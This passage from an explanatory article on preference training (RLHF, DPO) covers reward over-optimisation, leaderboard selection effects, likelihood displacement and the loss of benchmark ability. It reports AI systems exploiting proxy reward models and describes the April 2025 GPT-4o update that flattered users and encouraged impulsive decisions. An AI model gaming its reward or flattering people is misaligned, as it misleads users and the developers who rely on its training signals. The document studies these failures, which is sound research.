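Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

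The KL penalty, the standard defence in RLHF, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower. Out of 30,000, its top-scoring answer was about potholes, and the gold model rated it even higher than the sponge.

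### Noise alone can't explain the fall

Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent random noise Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,s$$

If true quality and noise vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. But this kind of noise alone never makes true quality fall as the proxy score rises, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

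They found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They study a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no method can improve average quality by more than

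$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are good.

Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the full range of the experiment, raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiment did not use human judgements or train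 the language model further.

### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening a preference margin once it is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

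Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low enough to let the model move far from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO degraded less than the other two methods.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well as Gao's formula, so the results support a hump in general more than that particular formula. Rafailov and colleagues also tried Park and colleagues' length penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the hump remained, so over-optimisation involves more than answers getting longer.

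The usual training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate had little relation to its loss or to the share of pairs it ranked correctly. For IPO, they were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and win rate.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two recorded answers, so it does not directly limit the probability of any other answer. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them equal probability. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The loss is lowest when the trained model gives A and B equal probability. It is therefore the same for a model that writes A and B half the time each as for one that almost always writes C, provided the second model is equally likely to write A or B the rest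 of the time.

Real data rarely contain such neat contradictions, but Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small network on a simulated task with a single preference pair. Both answers in the pair became less likely, and some answers outside it became much more likely. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that DPO and similar methods discourage movement away from the reference model using only recorded answers, which are a poor sample of what the model now writes. It proposes importance sampling as a remedy, which gives more weight to the recorded answers that the current model is more likely to produce.

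Moving far from the reference model isn't always harmful. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) let the reference model change during training, either by blending it with the current model at every step or by replacing it at intervals. When they tuned an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, periodic replacement raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.7%, and the Arena-Hard score from 15.9% to 20.2%. In tests on Pythia 2.8B, models trained with a changing reference model also wrote better-rated answers than models trained with a fixed one at the same KL divergence. Part of the gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard could still come from style.

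### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training, using the IPO loss for both so that the only difference was where the answers came from. Offline training used a fixed set of answer pairs. Online training sampled new pairs from the current model and used a proxy preference model, trained on the same fixed set, to label the better answer.

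The models were small versions of T5, an older Google model family, with 770 million parameters. As in Gao's set-up, a larger model supplied the true preferences, in this case one with 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues used four data sets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and arena conversations. Win rates rose and then fell with both online and offline training, but online training reached a higher peak on all four data sets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. It did so even though the team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

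Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary fixed set, except on the arena data, where they closed most of the gap with online training. Shuffling them slightly did no harm. The new model evidently had to be trained on each pair at roughly the stage when it would have written those answers itself.

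Using better answers in the fixed set did not solve the problem either. The team built another set from the answers of fully trained online models, which had very high win rates, and had the gold model label the pairs. A model trained on this set was only slightly better than the SFT model. The fixed sets that did help contained answers close to what the starting model would write.

These results make sense if a comparison is most useful when it is between answers the model is likely to give. A student who can't yet write an excellent essay might learn from a comparison of two of their own drafts, but not from being told which of two excellent essays is better. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) similarly recommends training on the model's own answers, even when they are not especially good. It groups on-policy sampling with methods, such as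 DPO, that actively lower the probability of rejected answers. Both are "mode-seeking", meaning that they concentrate probability on some of the good answers, whereas imitation spreads it across everything in the data.

Tang and colleagues also found that learning to rank answers is different from learning to write them. Their offline models picked the preferred answer in the fixed set 60% to 70% of the time. The online models did so less than half the time, but wrote better answers. This is another reason to be careful with preference accuracy, the measure that Kim and colleagues used.

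Training on fresh answers doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because the judgements of those answers can still be out of date. In the online runs, the proxy's judgements matched the gold model's less and less as the answers moved away from the pairs the proxy was trained on. On-policy data don't protect benchmark scores either. Qwen's GSM8K score fell after iterative DPO.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

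The obvious next step is to collect fresh judgements as well, by pausing from time to time and training a new reward model on the language model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by extending their formula to k equal rounds:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With the illustrative constants from the table and a total distance of d = 10, four rounds would give a gold score of about 4.2 instead of 1.4. But the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total, and either assumption could be wrong.

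Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated rounds of preference tuning can make matters worse. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, so the language model moves towards whatever kinds of answer the reward model overrates. Training the next reward model on those answers can reinforce its errors, and over several rounds the language model comes to earn high rewards for poor answers. They call this alignment collapse. In small simulations, it was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the judges wanted.

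Their remedy is to make the language model take the next reward model into account. To the current reward r, they add a term for the effect that an answer would have on retraining:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+s(x,y)$$

Here s(x, y) estimates how much the model's average reward would rise or fall after the reward model learned from answer y. If the reward model overrates an answer, accurate feedback on it will lower future scores, so s is negative and training favours the answer less. Gauthier and colleagues report that an approximate version prevented collapse in simulations and in tests with Llama 3.2 1B.

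That model is very small by current standards, and repeated rounds don't always end badly. Bai and colleagues got their benchmark gains from RLHF with regularly updated feedback.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also over-optimise a preference score without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the one with the highest rating. This works like best-of-n sampling, except that the developer chooses between whole models instead of single answers.

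Suppose 20 variants are equally good, and each measured rating equals the true rating plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected lead of the highest measured rating over the true one is

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\cdot 20\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{19}\,dz\approx 1.87\,\sigma$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The overstatement is 0.56σ with two variants, 1.54σ with ten and about 2.0σ with 27. Most of it therefore comes from the first few tries.

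Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this kind of selection was possible on Chatbot Arena, because some companies could test several anonymous variants at once and choose which one to release. In early 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

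To measure the effect of chance, they entered the same 8-billion-parameter model, Aya Vision, twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the noise is about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. Publishing the best of 20 such copies would overstate the rating by about 20 points on average, which implies an expected win rate of 53% against an equally good model.

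Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. Two release candidates for the 32-billion-parameter Aya Vision scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, though their summary of the same section gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

Unlike the 20 points produced by noise, most of a 50-point gain would reflect a real difference in popularity with arena voters. For the best of 20 variants to lead the average by 50 points, the measured ratings must have a standard deviation of about 27. With a noise level of 11, about 84% of the variance would be real, and by the formula for a noisy proxy, so would about 42 of the 50 points. The selected variant's rating would therefore overstate its popularity by only about 8 points, though the variant would not necessarily be more capable.

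The calculation assumes independent errors, which is reasonable when each variant receives its own votes. It is less reasonable for benchmarks, because closely related models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate that when a model is chosen from 27 related variants, its benchmark lead needs to be as large as if it had been chosen from 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

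### Training on arena data

Companies that test more models on the arena also receive more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, compared with less than a third for 83 open-weight models combined. This data can help a company's models win future votes because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

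To test how useful the arena data were, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures, changing only the share of arena data and keeping the amount of training the same. GPT-4o then compared each model's responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard's prompts, which come from the arena.

| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
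|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the arena. The MMLU results support a narrower claim, that a large improvement on arena-style prompts brought no improvement on exam questions. They are weak evidence that the training did damage. The model with the most arena data lost only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and it scored higher than the model with 30%. The experiment also used SFT, so it shows the value of training on the right prompts rather than the effect of preference tuning. A model that answers typical chat requests better after training on them has learned something useful, even if MMLU doesn't measure it.

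LMArena, which ran the site, disputed the paper when it came out, saying that any developer could submit models for testing, that it was not unfair for one developer to submit more than another, and that the leaderboard showed only the version a developer released. It also called the simulation flawed.

Showing only the released version doesn't remove the bias if the developer releases whichever variant scored highest, though new votes reduce it. If a variant had 3,000 votes when its developer chose it and collects 9,000 more after release, and all votes count equally, the overstatement shrinks to a quarter of its size, for example from 20 points to 5. But no number of new votes would correct for a variant that suits arena voters better than it suits other users.

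### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta announced the release of Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it reported an arena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. The rating was for an "experimental chat version" that, according to a note, Meta had optimised for conversation. The version that developers could download was different.

A few days later, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and that it would update its own policies. It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could read the answers, which were often long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

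A difference of 30 places is too large to be due to chance in the voting. Meta had evidently made an experimental version that voters liked much more than the one it released. Part of that version's appeal was its style, since it fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji. We cannot tell from the two ratings whether it was better or worse at mathematics or code, but they show that an arena rating applies only to the exact version people voted on, even when another version has almost the same name.

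### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It did not publish how much each change contributed, so the user ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

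The tests before release did not stop the update. Scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new model. The trial was unlikely to expose the model's flattery, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal encouraged. The standard evaluations missed it because none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. OpenAI later said it would block a release over problems like this even when user trials looked good.

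## Why does preference training change performance on tasks outside its data?

HH-RLHF consists mostly of chat conversations, yet training on it changed Llama 3.1's scores in mathematics, code and school science. This can happen because a language model uses the same parameters for every task. An update that makes one chat reply more likely than another also changes, at least slightly, the probabilities of answers to prompts that are not in the data. For DPO, we can calculate the direction and size of each update, which suggests several causes for these side effects. Experiments with remedies help to test these causes.

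### The DPO gradient

Let m be the preference margin for one pair, so that the loss on that pair is −log σ(βm). Training reduces the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters against its gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference model doesn't change, so the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\,\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

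The update's direction combines two equally weighted terms, one that raises the chosen answer's log-probability and one that lowers the rejected answer's. The size of the update is scaled by the weight βσ(−βm), where m is the margin. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(−βm) is the probability that the tuned model assigns to the wrong choice, so the weight shrinks as the model learns the pair. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at a margin of zero, 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.0007 at a margin of 50.

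DPO starts every pair with the same weight, β/2, because the margin measures only the change since training began. Even if the starting model already makes the chosen answer a million times as likely as the rejected one, DPO initially pushes their probabilities apart with the same weight as if the rejected answer were more likely.

In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked these components while tuning Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback. They concluded that the weight mainly limits overfitting and carries little information about how good an answer is. The push towards chosen answers had more influence at first, but the push away from rejected answers gradually came to dominate.

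The same gradient tells us what happens to other tasks. After one small step of size η on the pair, the log-probability of any answer y′ to any other prompt x′ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x'),\ \nabla\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions, negative when they conflict and zero when they are perpendicular. If y′ is the correct solution to an algebra problem x′, this inner product determines whether y′ becomes more or less likely. The DPO loss has no term for x′, so it doesn't penalize making the correct solution less likely.

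Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, base their analysis on a similar formula. They illustrate it with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where training on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9. When they fine-tuned language models on example answers, training also raised the probability that a model would answer one question with the answer to another question in the training set. This might explain some of the false statements that fine-tuned models make.

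### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's probability from 20% to 10% and the rejected answer's from 10% to 1%. The margin is log(0.5) − log(0.1), or about 1.6, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The loss falls even though the chosen answer is now half as likely and 19 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a model can minimise the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, even if the chosen answer's probability also falls, as long as it stays above zero.

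Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out when this fall occurs. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities and w for the weight. If training takes very small steps on a single pair, the log-probabilities change at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)=w\big(\|s^{+}\|^{2}-\langle s^{+},s^{-}\rangle\big),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)=w\big(\langle s^{+},s^{-}\rangle-\|s^{-}\|^{2}\big)$$

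The chosen answer's own gradient raises its log-probability, and a positive overlap with the rejected answer's gradient lowers it. Chen and colleagues find that the overlap is usually positive in practice. If the chosen answer's gradient has length 1, the rejected answer's has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8, their inner product is 1.2. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes at a rate of −0.2w and the rejected answer's at −1.05w, so the margin still grows, at 0.85w. If the gradients had equal length, the chosen answer's log-probability could not fall under this formula.

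Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability during successful training. They produced it even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely included harmless variants such as "yes".

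In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, but the models ended up refusing fewer. The researchers sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and marked a refusal as better than an answer that complied. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the researchers used a separate reward model to choose the better one. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing.

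Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose answers are too similar in the model's internal representations. They measure this with a score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\|H^{+}\|^{2}$$

H⁺ and H⁻ are sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The score computed from them has the same form as Chen and colleagues' rate for the chosen answer, with the sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients. On UltraFeedback, training on groups of 512 pairs with higher scores consistently lowered the chosen answers' probability more, while training on groups with low scores raised it. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

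Likelihood displacement doesn't necessarily lower benchmark scores. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general benchmarks, so in many cases the displaced probability probably moves to harmless alternatives. Their refusal results show how training can weaken the behaviour it targets, but they are not evidence about mathematics or factual knowledge.

### Probability moves to answers that were already likely

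Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability mainly to whichever answer was already most likely. This happens because of the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The table shows one training step of size 1 that penalizes only the rejected word. This step raises every other word's logit by that word's probability, so the most likely words get the largest increase.

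| Next word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | 70% | +0.70 | 82% |
| Chosen word | 15% | +0.15 | 10% |
| Another word | 10% | +0.10 | 6% |
| Rejected word | 5% | −0.95 | 1% |

The chosen word loses a third of its probability even though its logit rises. In a full DPO step, the push towards the chosen word would more than offset this loss, raising its probability to 33% in the example. In real answers, the two pushes often occur in different contexts, because once two answers differ by a word, the model predicts the rest of each from different preceding text. A push against a rejected word may then have no matching push towards a chosen one.

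Ren and Sutherland preference-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. In one run, the log-probability of the words the model ranked first rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while nearly all the other answers they tracked became less likely. This shift strengthens whatever habits the model started with, good or bad, and may make it repeat phrases. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which may be one reason training on a model's own answers tends to work better than training on a fixed set.

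In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the same pattern in Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 on average and that of the rejected answers by 26.4, so the margin grew by 14.5. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.6, more than that of the rejected answers, which DPO is meant to suppress. Over an 80-token answer, a drop of 11.9 makes each token only about 14% less likely on average.

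Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) found in *3D-Properties* that the effect of DPO also depends on how long training runs. In a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers, DPO at first made the chosen answers more likely. Later, the chosen answers became less likely and answers outside the preference data became more likely. Longer training could therefore undo an early improvement, even while the margin between chosen and rejected answers kept growing.

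### Length and quality in the margin

A margin can also grow without the model learning to tell a good answer from a bad one. Kim and colleagues show this by splitting the margin into two parts. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the average change per token in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and let ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ be their lengths in tokens. Then

$$m=\ell^{+}r^{+}-\ell^{-}r^{-}=\underbrace{\frac{r^{+}+r^{-}}{2}\,(\ell^{+}-\ell^{-})}_{\text{length part}}+\underbrace{(r^{+}-r^{-})\,\frac{\ell^{+}+\ell^{-}}{2}}_{\text{quality part}}$$

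Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The chosen answer's total log-probability rises by 3 and the rejected one's by 1, so the margin between them grows by 2. All of that gain comes from the 200-token difference in length, and none from quality.

If the rejected answer is 200 tokens longer than the chosen one, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 gives a margin of 2. This also makes the chosen answer less likely, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs with long rejected answers often cause displacement.

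The name "quality" is too narrow for the second part, which includes any difference between the answers that the model picks up token by token. A friendlier tone or more bold text would count as much as a correct fact. The formula also doesn't give the size of each part in a real model. It does explain how pairs of answers with very different lengths can cause large updates that teach the model little about which answer is better.

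### Preference margins and logic in three 7B models

If a margin can grow without the model improving, developers who use it to choose between training settings may pick a worse model. Pollanen (2026) tested this in *The Viscosity of Logic* by tuning Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B with 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run took 200 steps with four pairs per step and updated only a small set of added parameters.

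To test logic, Pollanen used three questions and measured how much more probability per token each model gave to the right answer than to a wrong one. In Llama 2, this score had a correlation of −0.91 with the preference margin across the 13 settings, so the settings that most separated chosen from rejected answers were generally the worst for logic. The correlation was +0.27 in Mistral, and Pollanen does not report one for Qwen. A developer who used the margin to judge logic would have been misled with Llama 2 and would have learned little with Mistral.

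The Llama 2 correlation of −0.91 is statistically strong, but it doesn't measure how much ability the model lost. Small changes in a model that was failing throughout can produce such a correlation. Pollanen describes the model's logic scores as flat across the sweep, and at β = 0.01 they averaged −0.95, meaning that the model favoured wrong answers. The paper also doesn't state whether its margins include the factor β, which varies 200-fold across the runs, so the model with the largest reported margin may not be the one that changed most.

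The logic score averages only three questions, so one question can decide the result. At β = 0.01, Mistral's average of +0.04 combined one score of +2.38 with two negative ones. Its average was positive at only three values of β between 0.008 and 0.012, and the sign could change when Pollanen repeated a run with a different random seed. Pollanen also reports that Mistral's GSM8K score peaked at β = 0.02 and calls its logic scores there strongly negative, but the main table gives a logic score of −0.02, which is practically zero.

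Pollanen also found signs of lasting damage. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01 had worse logic scores than models trained only for 200 steps at β = 0.01 (−0.12 against +0.29, averaged over five seeds). But the first group trained for twice as long, so the extra steps could be responsible. *Capability Traps in DPO* describes a similar test and reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting.

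These results are a good reason for developers not to rely on the margin alone. They don't show that DPO generally harms reasoning, because they come from short training runs on three older 7-billion-parameter models, tested on a few questions that were scored by the models' probabilities instead of their written answers.

### Mixing in pretraining data, or raising the KL penalty

A better way to test a suspected cause is to try a remedy aimed at it. If the remedy restores benchmark scores while keeping the preference gain, that is evidence for the cause.

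Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's RLHF training recovered part of the lost benchmark performance without lowering contractors' preference for the model's outputs. This suggests that the model had lost abilities because RLHF did not reinforce them.

Raising the KL penalty worked less well for InstructGPT. Kim and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 in DPO on newer 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and found that a higher β generally preserved more ability but reduced the gain in preference accuracy.

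The penalty may not prevent these changes because it compares the tuned model with the reference model only on prompts from the preference data. If that data contains no translation prompts, a model could stay close to the reference on everyday requests and still change its French translations. Pretraining text covers many more tasks, so training on it preserves performance on them more directly.

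Averaging a model's weights from before and after tuning can work better than mixing in old data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data, but this was still only about 0.01% of the original pretraining set. Averaging did better on two of three benchmarks.

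### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging needs no further training. If θ₀ holds the parameters before preference tuning and θ₁ those after it, the new model is

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{0}+\alpha\,\theta_{1}$$

An α of 0 gives the starting model and an α of 1 gives the tuned one. Lin and colleagues compared averaging at values in between with other ways of limiting change to the model, including stopping early, penalising movement of the weights and training only a small set of added parameters. All the methods recovered some benchmark performance and gave up some reward. Averaging kept more ability at any given reward than almost any other method. Each α trades a different amount of reward for benchmark performance, so there is no single figure for how much averaging recovers.

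Averaging works better than stopping early, which suggests that part of the movement away from θ₀ hurts benchmark scores without raising the reward much. If all of the movement raised reward and lowered ability at the same fixed rate, averaging would have no advantage. Lin and colleagues found direct support for this in the model's lower layers, where averaging improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

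Their main experiments also help separate general forgetting from effects specific to DPO. They sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model to imitate the one that a reward model rated highest. Unlike DPO, this training does not explicitly lower the probability of a rejected answer. Translation and reading comprehension still got steadily worse as the reward rose, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Likelihood displacement therefore can't be the only cause of the alignment tax.

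### Changing the balance between chosen and rejected answers

If DPO loses ability because it pushes chosen answers down along with rejected ones, then supporting the chosen answers should help. The usual way is to add an imitation term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)\big]$$

The push towards the chosen answer now has a weight of βσ(−βm) + λ. With the common settings β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the imitation part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part, and its share grows as the model learns the pair. Cho and colleagues analysed the loss and found that λ has to be chosen carefully, because values of 0.1 or less left DPO's problem in place and a value of 10 moved the model far from the reference.

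In Razin and colleagues' experiments, adding an imitation term prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, measured by a length-adjusted version of their score, raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. Both results support their explanation of the fall, but neither shows whether benchmark scores would recover.

The benchmark results for CPO and ORPO, which both include an imitation loss, are mixed. CPO lowered Mistral 7B's MMLU score, while ORPO did not lower the UltraChat model's knowledge score and achieved at least half of DPO's Arena-Hard gain. Neither method uses a reference model, so we can't attribute these results to the imitation term alone.

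Weakening the push against rejected answers has better support. MaPPO, which does this when the two answers are close in quality, recovered most of Qwen's loss on GSM8K and also raised its Arena-Hard score. The push against rejected answers was therefore the main cause of the loss, at least in that case. Chen and colleagues also report that rebalancing the push toward preferred answers and the push against rejected ones often improved benchmark results across several methods.

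Mouiche and Bahi weaken the downward push on a rejected answer only once that answer has become very unlikely. In Pythia 410M, this made the chosen answers rise by about 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9, while keeping roughly 60% of the margin. Mouiche and Bahi also tested Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which trains the model to imitate both answers before DPO so that the rejected one is less unlikely. Ren and Sutherland had reported win rates over ordinary training of up to 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude, but in Mouiche and Bahi's test the chosen answers still fell by 12.2. A remedy can therefore improve answers without stopping displacement, which is another reason not to treat displacement as a direct measure of lost ability.

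### Choosing which pairs to train on

Kim and colleagues left the DPO loss alone and changed the data. They scored each pair on three features:

- The reference margin is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token under the starting model. A pair is risky if this is far from zero in either direction.
- The length difference is the gap between the answers in tokens. A large gap is risky because it can produce a large update that says little about quality.
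- The similarity to benchmark data measures how much vocabulary the prompt and chosen answer share with material from the benchmarks, with more weight on rarer words.

To test each feature, they sorted the HH-RLHF pairs by that feature's risk score, divided them into fifths and tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Each cell below gives the average drop in score across five benchmarks, then the gain in preference accuracy, both in percentage points.

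| Pairs | Reference margin | Length difference | Similarity to benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second fifth | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third fifth | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

Training on the pairs with the most extreme reference margins caused by far the largest loss of ability and one of the smallest preference gains. Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs either repeat a preference the model already has or require it to reverse a strong one. The first kind can still do harm because every pair starts with the same weight in the DPO gradient, so training keeps strengthening a preference the model already had. Larger length differences within a pair also tended to bring larger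 losses, though less consistently. The pairs' similarity to the benchmark data affected preference gains but had no clear effect on the loss of ability.

Kim and colleagues then combined the three scores in a method called BALIGN and trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. The next table again lists benchmark loss first, then preference gain.

| Model and pairs | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
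|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.4 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 3.2 | 0.9 / 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.4 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 0.9 / 10.8 |
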